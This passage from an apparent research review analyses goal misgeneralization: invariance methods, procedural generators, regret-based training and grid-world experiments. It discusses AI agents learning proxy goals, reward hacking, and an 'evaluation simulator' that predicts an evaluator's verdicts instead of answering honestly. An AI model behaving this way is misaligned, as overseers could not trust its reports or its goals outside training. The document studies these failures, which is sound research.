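Because ISR-Cov uses variances, it can detect some proxies whose means stay fixed. Suppose the fixed proxy from the first example has a variance of 0.25 in one environment and 0.5 in another, while the invariant feature's variance remains 1. The difference in variance between the environments is zero for the invariant feature and 0.25 for the proxy, so ISR-Cov removes the proxy, whereas ISR-Mean would keep it. Invariant risk minimization could also reject the proxy, since the proxy's best weight falls from 8 in the first environment to 4 in the second.

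If the generator freezes the proxy's whole distribution, both entries are zero and ISR-Cov cannot distinguish the proxy from the invariant feature. For the tied proxies, giving each its own extra noise in some environments changes the variance of their difference, which ISR-Cov can detect. If the generator adds the same noise to both, the noise cancels in the difference, leaving its variance unchanged.

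The two-environment guarantee of Wang and colleagues depends on a single parameter that controls noise in every spurious feature at once, including those nobody has thought of. A real generator has no such parameter unless developers find a way to add noise to everything except what the intended goal is about.

ISR-Mean, ISR-Cov and iterative feature matching, the method of Chen and colleagues, all require the user to specify the number of invariant features, which could reveal a frozen proxy. With one invariant feature and one frozen proxy, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov would find two unchanged directions where the user had specified one. Iterative feature matching removes features until the specified number remains. A frozen proxy matches in every group of environments, so the procedure would run out of environments before reaching that number. A developer who knew the true number would realise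 that something was wrong, but not which direction to discard. In practice, someone has to estimate the number, and counting the unchanged directions would include the proxy.

### Seeds and environments

Developers often describe the variety of their training by the number of seeds. A seed is the number that starts a generator's sequence of random choices, so each seed produces a different level or task. But in the theorems, each environment is a distribution. A million seeds run through one generator with fixed ranges are a million draws from the same distribution, so they may amount to a single environment.

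Arjovsky and colleagues likewise note that two random subsets of a large dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting levels by seed is also a random split. For a feature with variance 1, the averages of two random halves typically differ by about 0.06 if there are a thousand levels and by about 0.002 if there are a million. Adding seeds therefore makes the halves more alike, when an invariance method needs them to differ. Extra seeds can still help an agent in other ways, for instance by making levels harder to memorise.

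Each seed could count as its own environment if a developer recorded many episodes on each level and labeled them by seed. The list θ_e would then contain every random choice behind that level, possibly thousands of them, and there really would be a million environments. The rank argument applies to these environments as well. If the program always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the coin is there in all million environments.

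Sorting is more promising than random splitting. Developers who have logged the generator's settings can separate low-friction levels from high-friction ones, which gives two groups with different distributions. The groups still differ only in ways that the generator's parameters vary, so sorting recovers variation that pooled training ignores but adds none. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Sorting by settings chosen before an episode begins should be fairly safe, but sorting by the agent's final score would not be. The agent would have touched the coin in nearly every high-scoring episode and in few low-scoring ones, and the relation between the coin and the reward would appear to differ between the groups.

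### Exceptions at a constant rate

An invariance test checks whether a feature's reliability changes across environments. If 90% of cows stood in pasture in both countries of the earlier example, green would predict "cow" equally well in each, and it would pass the test even though one cow in ten stands somewhere else.

By contrast, an agent trained on reward loses reward on every exception. Suppose a developer builds two versions of a CoinRun-like game, with 10 points for touching the coin, and trains on equal numbers of levels from each. Assume that an agent that always goes right reaches every coin at the right-hand end and misses every other coin.

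| Misplaced coins in version A | Misplaced coins in version B | Does the proxy's reliability change? | Average points lost by always going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | No | 0 |
| 2% | 2% | No | 0.2 |
| 1% | 3% | Yes | 0.2 |

With a constant rate of 2%, the invariance test has nothing to detect, but a million levels still include 20,000 distinguishing instances, and an agent that seeks the coin earns more reward on average. This advantage does not depend on whether the exceptions are evenly spread. Designed variation can therefore fail the theorems' conditions and still favor the intended goal during training. Experiments in generated games have measured how well reinforcement learning responds to such a small difference in reward.

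The fixed proxy in the first numerical example shows why exceptions may not be enough. It has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it points to the wrong answer in 2.3% of instances in every environment. The most accurate classifier still gives it four times the weight of the invariant feature, because the invariant feature alone is wrong 15.9% of the time. If the invariant feature had a variance of 0.01, its weight would be 200 against the proxy's 8, and reversing the proxy would cause almost no errors.

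Exceptions at a constant rate therefore help most when the agent can clearly perceive what the intended goal concerns, as it can with a coin. An agent may find it much harder to judge whether a program does what its user wanted than whether it passes its tests. If so, passing the tests could remain a useful proxy despite a fair number of exceptions. This last point is extrapolated from a model of classifiers, so it suggests what to look for in agents but does not predict how often it will happen.

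### Exceptional cases that people choose

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that exceptions to their diversity condition have measure zero in the linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues say much the same of their own condition. Arjovsky and colleagues also say that they could not formulate a nonlinear version and prove that it holds almost everywhere, so nonlinear methods lack even this reassurance.

If a generator has fewer parameters than there are spurious features, and the feature means vary linearly with those parameters, all its environments lie on a flat surface that has no volume in the full space of means. Drawing each parameter from a continuous range spreads the environments over that surface but never moves them off it. Every set of environments this generator can produce is therefore an exception to the guarantee, even though such exceptions have measure zero among all conceivable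 sets.

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose such cases. They leave a quantity at its default because the task works that way, or let one setting control several quantities for convenience. They may also fix a rule so that every level can be completed. Mehta and colleagues' lunar-lander task varied one parameter, and every task that Szot and colleagues generated ended with the same completion call. A probability distribution that spreads smoothly over all possible environments would almost never produce such cases, but these two choices were not careless and do not show that an agent learned a bad proxy.

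The same thing happens in research on invariance itself, where people who knew the theory well built two exceptions of measure zero, one in the variances and one in the means, though both designs suited the questions the researchers were asking. The benchmark task that could not test ISR-Cov, because its spurious variance never changed, came from researchers who had proposed invariant risk minimization. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues gave the added noise the same means in every training environment and changed only its covariances, which their method could use.

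Even Chen and colleagues' proof, which allows for an adversary, relies on fresh random noise in every spurious direction. A developer could try to imitate this by adding independent variation to every spurious feature, but would first need to identify those features.

Unlike researchers who collect data from hospitals or countries, designers can inspect and change the source of the variation. They can run the generator at many settings, measure the features they suspect an agent might pursue, and check whether any combination of those features keeps the same relation to success at every setting. This would reveal both the fixed proxy and the tied pair in the examples above, and the designers could then give each its own parameter. However, the check covers only the features they measure. A proxy that nobody thought to measure is more likely than the others to have stayed fixed, because nobody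 thought to randomise it either.

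## Proofs about goals that training cannot tell apart

The invariance theorems are about classifiers and apply to agents only by analogy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved results directly about agents and goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. These results depend on whether two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, so applying them does not involve counting spurious features.

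### Training distributions as interventions

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the world, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the utility, the score that training maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. In CoinRun, the coin's position would be a variable in the world, the agent's moves would be decisions, and the reward for touching the coin would be the utility.

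An intervention changes how one or more variables are distributed and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. For example, a generator that starts placing coins at random intervenes on the coin's position. Each intervention yields one distribution of tasks, so it corresponds to an environment in the invariance theorems. Usually, only a small fraction of the possible interventions are available in training. In this formalism, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every intervention. It is robustly capable on a set of interventions if its policy for each one is optimal.

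Two definitions then describe a proxy goal Ũ. Training has goal-environment ambiguity between its objective U and Ũ if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training intervention. The goals diverge substantially if, under some intervention, every optimal policy for Ũ scores far below the best possible score on U.

By Lemma 1, if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training method may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, then it may output one whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every intervention, in training and outside it. Because of the ambiguity, this agent's policies are also optimal for U in training, so it counts as robustly capable there and the training method may output it. But it does badly on U under some other intervention, because the goals diverge.

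This argument does not depend on the number of environments. A developer could add any number of interventions on friction, wall texture and enemy speed, and the proof would still hold as long as going right remained as good as seeking the coin under each of them. The frozen proxy in the Gaussian model survived for much the same reason.

Ambiguity is in one respect easier to remove than a failure of invariance. Misplacing a constant 2% of coins gave an invariance method nothing to detect, but it removes the ambiguity because "go right" is no longer optimal for an agent that can see the coin. The lemma therefore no longer applies. This result requires exact optimality, since an agent that only needs to earn 98% of the available reward can still ignore the misplaced coins.

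### Learning to predict the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma for the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about matters its developers cannot check. They represent the system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under this model, and truthful if it is correct. They prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful policies coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

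The difficulty is that a person or a program has to decide which answers are correct. In one of their examples, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer supplies the training labels. Even if every training label is right, the agent can earn full reward either by giving the correct label or by giving the label the engineer would give. These two policies differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that follows the second policy is called an "evaluation simulator".

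Theorem 5.1, one of two theorems about such agents, covers evaluators that make learnable mistakes in training, meaning that the agent's best guess at the truth sometimes differs from its best guess at the evaluator's verdict. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because the reward goes to answers that match the verdict. Random mistakes are less harmful, because if an engineer accidentally mislabels one snippet in ten, the most probable verdict is still the correct one.

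Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but makes mistakes under at least one intervention outside training. Training is then ambiguous between rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator, and by Lemma 1 it may produce the evaluation simulator.

Together, the theorems explain why adding environments with correct feedback does not solve the problem. The table applies them to three ways of extending the code example, assuming the honest agent can find the subtle bugs.

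| Added to the training data | Honest agent | Agent that simulates the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| More code that the engineer judges correctly | Full reward | Full reward |
| Code with subtle bugs, with the engineer's labels | Loses reward | Full reward |
| Code with subtle bugs that the developers planted, with correct labels | Full reward | Loses reward |

The two agents give the same answers when the engineer is right, so the new data cannot separate them. The data do separate them when the engineer is predictably wrong, but the reward then favours the simulator. So with a fixed evaluator, no instance can both distinguish the two goals and have the correct reward.

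Planting bugs helps because the developers know something about the code that the engineer cannot see, so it in effect replaces the evaluator with a better one. An agent could still learn to predict the better evaluator's verdict, and it would then go wrong on bugs that neither the engineer nor the developers know about. Friedl and colleagues similarly argue that better instruments can reveal hidden facts but will probably never reveal all of them.

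According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The impossibility theorem also assumes that the strategy is "indifferent" between agents that are robustly capable in training. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either one.

Training on behaviour alone does not guarantee indifference in this sense. Gradient descent from a given starting network might always arrive at the honest agent, even though the simulator would have scored just as well. The theorem would not apply to developers who could prove this, or to those whose training method also examined the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The conclusion follows quickly from the premises, and how much the theorem shows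 about a training method depends mostly on how plausible it is that the method is indifferent.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's decision affects only its reward and nothing else in its surroundings. This assumption fits a question-answering system better than a system that edits files for an hour. Lemma 1 does not require it.

### When distinguishing instances are rare

Real training stops short of the optimum, so an agent may keep a proxy goal even after developers have removed the exact ambiguity between it and the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how common distinguishing instances have to be. Their condition for a non-distinguishing level is slightly weaker than goal-environment ambiguity, because some policies may be optimal for the intended goal but not for the proxy. The proof of Lemma 1 uses only the weaker condition.

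The proofs use returns scaled to between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing by a margin C. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Training may stop once the average return is within ε, the optimisation slack, of the best possible.

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels, as domain randomization does. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal.

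The policy in the proof pursues the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Since a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, its average training loss is at most α. For example, if α is 1% and ε is 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is below ε, so it counts as a good solution. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.45.

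The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy that loses half the available return on each distinguishing level has an average training loss of α/2, so with the same slack, training does not rule it out until α reaches 4%. Ruling out a proxy that loses less return on each distinguishing level takes more of those levels. This follows from the proof, although the theorem does not state it.

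The proxy's average loss depends on the share of distinguishing levels, not their number, so drawing more levels from the same generator leaves it unchanged. Better optimisation helps by shrinking ε. If ε were zero, any positive share of distinguishing levels would exclude a policy that loses return on all of them.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that averaging cannot hide poor performance on rare levels. A policy's regret on a level is the highest return any policy could achieve there minus its own return. Minimax expected regret training aims to find the policy that minimizes the highest expected regret an adversary can cause by choosing the distribution of levels.

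An agent that always goes right has zero regret on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end and high regret on levels where it misses the coin. No matter how rarely the original generator put the coin elsewhere, the adversary can select only levels where it is elsewhere. Training then penalises the agent on nearly every episode until it goes to the coin.

Theorem 2 shows that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return for the intended goal in deployment, whatever the distribution of levels there. In this model, the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. This bound does not depend on the training share α.

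The guarantee weakens in two realistic cases. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst distribution, the bound worsens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. If the agent cannot observe everything about the level, the bound has to include the regret that even the best policy could not avoid. That regret could be large when the agent cannot perceive well what the intended goal concerns.

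Regret matters here because maximising the worst-case return would not work. Suppose some mazes have no route to the cheese. Every policy earns zero on them, so the worst-case return is zero for both a policy that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner, and the objective does not distinguish them. Regret on these mazes is also zero, but an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them, so it looks for mazes where a better policy would have earned more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for worst-case return can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

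### The two assumptions behind the regret guarantee

Theorem 2 requires that, once the adversary has found levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, training can include them and the reward on them correctly favours the intended goal. Developers do not need to know the proxy or recognise such levels in advance.

The first assumption is that every deployment level is one the generator can produce, since the adversary chooses only among those levels. If the program always puts the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that goes right has no regret on any level, so the adversary cannot find one that reveals the wrong goal. The theorem still holds, but it does not cover a game in which the coin moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a case with no distinguishing levels before deployment may need different assumptions, and they point to work in which an agent in an unfamiliar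 situation can ask an expert at a penalty.

The rank problem of the Gaussian model recurs here in another form, because an adversary can make rare settings common but cannot add a parameter to the generator.

The second assumption is about the grader. Theorem 2 can work against the developers here, because its proof holds for any reward function, right or wrong. Suppose the reward comes from the engineer who misses subtle bugs. An honest agent then has high regret on exactly the code that the engineer misjudges, so a regret-maximising adversary will select that code and train the agent on it until its answers match the engineer's. The theorem therefore guarantees an evaluation simulator when the evaluator is predictable. Ordinary training might have left the honest agent unchanged, because the engineer's mistakes were too rare to matter.

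Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from combining them. It suggests that developers should be more cautious about searching for high-regret tasks when a language model has written the verifier than when the reward is for touching a coin. As a possible remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

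### Possible and likely

All these arguments about proxies concern what training permits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Theorem 1 characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralization and does not model inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues also leave out inductive bias, by assuming indifference between such solutions. If inductive bias reliably favoured the intended goal, agents could rarely learn a proxy even where training permits one.

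A learner that prefers simpler solutions might end up honest, because an honest agent only has to judge code, while an agent that perfectly simulates the engineer also has to know which bugs the engineer overlooks. But the same preference could just as well favour the simulator if the engineer relies on a few surface features that are easier to compute than correctness.

Developers may also be able to influence the bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an attempt that gives the agent its task in natural language. Some proxies may also do limited harm. Friedl and colleagues cite earlier work that bounds an agent's behaviour in new situations, assuming its learned goal stays correlated with the training objective there.

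In CoinRun the bias went the other way, and the effect also occurs outside games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studied language models trained on multiple-choice questions with a reward that was correct but confounded with the answer's position. It found that this reward decoupled the models' reasoning from the options they selected.

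The theorems therefore do not estimate how often an agent will learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. They do show that a developer who relies on a favourable inductive bias cannot confirm it from the training score.

### Choosing environments to identify a reward

A more optimistic theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function. In a single fixed environment this is impossible in general, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent version of this limit, in which the observer cannot detect changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. It also cannot detect potential shaping, which moves reward between one step and the next without affecting which behaviour is best.

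*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments and distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity arises because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no behaviour in any environment. It can never be removed, but it is harmless. "Experimental" ambiguity arises when the environments observed so far do not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

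Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. It may value only x, or also a square y on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding, and in another, the agent prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

If the observer can set the environment's transitions freely, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε here is the permitted error in the inferred reward. The observer first pairs up the states and has the agent choose one from each pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst. Then, in every other state, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states,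 and adjusts the odds by binary search. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

Few observers have that much control. For a restricted set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this rule extracts nearly as much information as the best strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more environments. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes where the largest reward was 10, even the best method restricted to a single environment misjudged some state's reward by more than 5.

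*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states more exactly when environments differ enough to identify a reward. It considers two experts that share a reward but act in different environments. Each expert's policy determines the reward except for one unknown number per state, the long-run value of being in that state. Because the experts share a reward, each state-action pair gives an equation linking the two sets of unknowns. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1.

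In a grid of 100 squares, changing the share of random movement from 20% to 40% was enough to meet this condition. In the Gaussian model, randomising a single parameter like this could expose at most one direction. It reveals much more here because the observer knows each expert's exact probability of taking each action in each state, and because the experts have adapted fully to each environment.

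Even so, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable, such as the wind, that neither the agent nor anything else in the environment affects. For example, a reward that depends only on the wind doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't do anything to earn it. Rolland and colleagues show that we need not identify the reward to predict optimal behaviour in a new environment. If watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward, then any reward that fits the earlier experts already leads to optimal behaviour there. In their windy grid, four experts facing different winds were enough to meet this condition. If a later environment gave the agent control over the wind, the unidentified part of the reward would begin to affect its behaviour.

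*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to training. A teacher who knows the true reward gives feedback to a learner, which infers a reward from that feedback and acts on it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Feedback can reveal the weights only along the directions in which possible courses of action differ, so unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward ambiguous in another. The columns of the matrix K limited a generator in the same way.

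The algorithm picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within them. In a test with 50 small grid worlds, it reached zero regret on the ten held-out worlds, while feedback sampled uniformly across environments left substantially more regret under the same budget. The held-out worlds came from the same generator as the others, so the test did not cover features that the generator never varied.

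### Inferring a goal and instilling one

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer studies an agent whose reward is already fixed, and the agent's behaviour in each new environment gives evidence about that reward. In training, developers have to use the reward to specify the right behaviour in each environment, and the agent changes in response. Results about inferring a fixed reward therefore do not show that a few well-chosen training environments would determine which goal an agent learns.

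This removes one of the two assumptions behind Theorem 2. Amin and Singh still need environments in which the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, just as developers need distinguishing instances, but nobody has to know what the agent should do there. A psychologist can learn that a mouse prefers the nearer food without deciding which food it should prefer, whereas a developer whose grader is wrong about a distinguishing instance will teach the agent the proxy.

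Friedl and colleagues draw a related contrast between training and auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. The auction reveals a preference the bidder already has, and it works only because the winner receives the object. Training, by contrast, is meant to shape preferences so that honest behaviour continues once it is no longer rewarded.

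Inference also requires that the agent have a single reward and pursue it optimally in every environment. A trained policy might instead seek the coin in one kind of level and run right in another, and each environment would then show only what the agent does there. The learner of Larian and colleagues avoids this problem because its designers built it to infer a single reward and plan from it. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate reward component whose contents the feedback could determine.

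The methods may be more useful after training than during it. Developers could put a trained agent into chosen environments, as the psychologist does with the mouse, and see which goals its behaviour rules out. If the agent turned out to pursue a proxy, they would have found distinguishing instances, but they would still need a reliable reward on those instances before training on them could help.

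## Experiments in generated game worlds

In a simple game, experimenters can write a reward that is correct on every level. They can therefore add training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and measure how many an agent needs before it stops pursuing the proxy. Since they also write the level generator, they can choose how strongly the proxy correlates with the intended goal.

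### What varied in the original games

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun and three maze games, all adapted from Procgen. Each generator varied the layout from level to level but kept one fact about the rewarded objects the same. The researchers changed that fact only after training.

| Game | Constant in training | Changed in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is at a random place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
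| Maze I | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese is at a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | The goal is a yellow line, at a random place | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In Maze II, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earn the same reward throughout training. When tested with a yellow gem and a line of another colour, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

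In Keys and Chests, an agent earns reward only by opening a chest, and each chest uses up a key. While keys are scarce, an agent can do well by collecting as many keys as possible and opening chests along the way. Once keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Unlike the corner in Maze I, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the intended goal even in training.

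An agent that misses the coin may be incompetent or may be pursuing the wrong goal. To distinguish these failures, Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition that compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a policy that walked to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in CoinRun they counted outcomes instead. If an agent died or got stuck on levels like those in its training, they recorded a capability failure. If it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end of the level, they recorded goal misgeneralization.

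To measure the effect of exceptions with these counts, they trained a series of agents, each on a generator that placed the coin at random in a different share of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, an agent that always goes right loses very little reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents learned. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, nobody tried a smaller share in CoinRun, so the smallest share that would greatly reduce misgeneralization in that game may be below 2%.

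A second experiment, in Maze I, varied how far the cheese could be from the upper right corner during training. The generator placed the cheese at random within a region in that corner, and Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The experimenters found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner had become an imperfect strategy. One possible reason is that a moderate region creates a new proxy, which is to head for the upper right and then look around for cheese. An agent that does this earns full reward on every training level and fails only when the cheese is elsewhere.

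### Choosing levels by regret

Practical versions of minimax regret training are called regret-based unsupervised environment design. In these methods, an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them.

Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of its cycles, it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, runs the current agent on them without training it, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In the remaining cycles, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their estimates. A rare level that exposes a proxy can therefore stay in the buffer and be used for training repeatedly, but only after the generator has produced it by chance.

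The second method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), adds a third step. After each round of training, it copies the levels it has just used, makes 12 random edits to each copy, and scores the copies too. An edit might add a wall or move the agent's starting square. In the main experiments, the edits could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but they could not make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing.

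Both methods require the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used two estimates of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return any attempt on that level has achieved, minus the agent's current average. The "oracle" estimate uses the true maximum, computed with a graph algorithm. In their version of Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 collection orders per level, an approach that is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

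The difference between the oracle and the practical estimate matters most on levels where the agent always fails. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and the agent always goes to the corner instead. With the discount used, the best return is about 0.99 and the agent's return is zero, so the oracle regret is about 0.99. The practical estimate stays at zero until the agent happens to reach the cheese, because until then no attempt has earned a higher return.

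### The share of exceptions that agents needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of the tasks as grid worlds on a 13-by-13 board, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the top left corner. Cheese on a Dish, their version of Maze II, usually puts the cheese and a dish on the same square, and reaching either one ends the episode. Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing levels.

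For each world, they wrote one generator for mostly non-distinguishing levels and another for mostly distinguishing levels, then mixed levels from both. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels.

| World | Share domain randomization needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
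| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with the oracle; ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization |

The agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal. Agents that did badly on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy did well on ordinary levels, and they scored highly on the distinguishing levels when measured by the proxy.

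These shares correspond to large numbers of levels, but in theory the share matters rather than the number. Each training run in the two cheese worlds lasted 200 million steps in total across 256 parallel copies of the game, and each copy received a fresh maze every 128 steps, which makes about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 15,600 of them came from the distinguishing generator. Agents trained by domain randomization in Cheese in the Corner still learned to go to the corner, though a designer might well have thought that many counterexamples sufficient.

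Training longer with domain randomization helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish when Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training beyond 200 million steps. This fits their first theorem, since further training should reduce the optimisation slack. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns. Even 1,500 million steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

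CoinRun needed at most 2%, so the required share varies at least fivefold between similar-looking games. This may be partly because a CoinRun agent running right passes close to many misplaced coins and touches some by accident, which lets it learn that coins give reward. A mouse heading for the corner of a maze may cross the cheese less often. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The required share also depends on how prominently the proxy appears in what the agent sees. An agent in these grid worlds receives a stack of yes-or-no maps, such as one for the walls and one for its own position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese one map and the dish six identical ones, to bias the agents towards the dish. When they reduced the six to one, all the methods, including domain randomization, became somewhat robust even at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely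 to fail but left the regret-based methods about as robust as before. The extra maps changed neither the reward nor the share of distinguishing levels. So a designer cannot take 2% or 10% from these games as a safe share for another task, where a proxy may be far easier to perceive than the intended goal.

The regret-based methods succeeded by choosing a larger share of distinguishing levels for training than the generator supplied, which they did in nearly every setting. Each run took about twice as much computing time for the same amount of training, because the methods also had to play levels to score them.

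Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each Cheese in the Corner setting on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Higher shares and more advanced methods generally produced agents that collected the cheese in more positions, but some agents had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect it. An average over random test levels would hide a small blind spot.

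In a variation on this world, the exceptions placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods selected the restricted exceptions and sometimes, but not reliably, generalised to the whole board. That is encouraging for designers who can think of mild exceptions but not extreme ones.

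### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL was the most robust method with the oracle, succeeding in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. With the practical estimate, it did worse than plain domain randomization in Keys and Chests.

An agent can open at most three chests on either kind of level in that world, because there are never more than three usable pairs of key and chest. With ten chests in the maze, an agent often earns a high return by luck, and the practical estimate then indicates that it could do better. With only three chests, this is rare, so the estimate understates regret on the levels that would reveal that an agent pursues keys too much. The adversary did not favour those levels, and ACCEL's ability to copy and refine high-scoring levels seems to have made the problem worse than under PLR.

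The reward was correct throughout and the generator produced distinguishing levels, so these two assumptions of the regret theorem held. But the theorem also assumes that the adversary can find the levels with the highest regret, and the adversary in this experiment could not. The problem may well be worse in tasks where the intended behaviour is hard to find by chance, because the regret estimate depends on at least one earlier success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best return, or using the predictions of a learned value function.

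Adversaries that chose levels for the lowest return instead of the highest regret favoured impossible levels, as the theory had suggested. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary mazes, but in around 80% of the mazes in the buffer in most runs. The agents then failed on ordinary levels as well, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

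### Exceptions that the generator never produces

When α is zero, PLR cannot help because it only replays what the generator made. ACCEL with its standard edits fails for the same reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these edits with others that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

In one variant, the last edit to each level reset the cheese's position, placing it away from the corner only with probability α. This did worse than the standard edits because the edited copy of a distinguishing level was usually an ordinary level. In another variant, the last edit moved the cheese to a random square regardless of α. This filled the buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the generator never produced distinguishing levels.

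A person, not the adversary, supplied the missing direction of variation by including in the edits a randomised parameter that the generator lacked. A designer can do this without knowing the proxy in advance. A cheese maze consists of walls, a starting square and the position of the cheese, so randomising all three will break the link between the cheese and the corner. It is harder to list everything that could vary in a mock shopping application with a database and dozens of tools.

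### Colour, shape and the random seed

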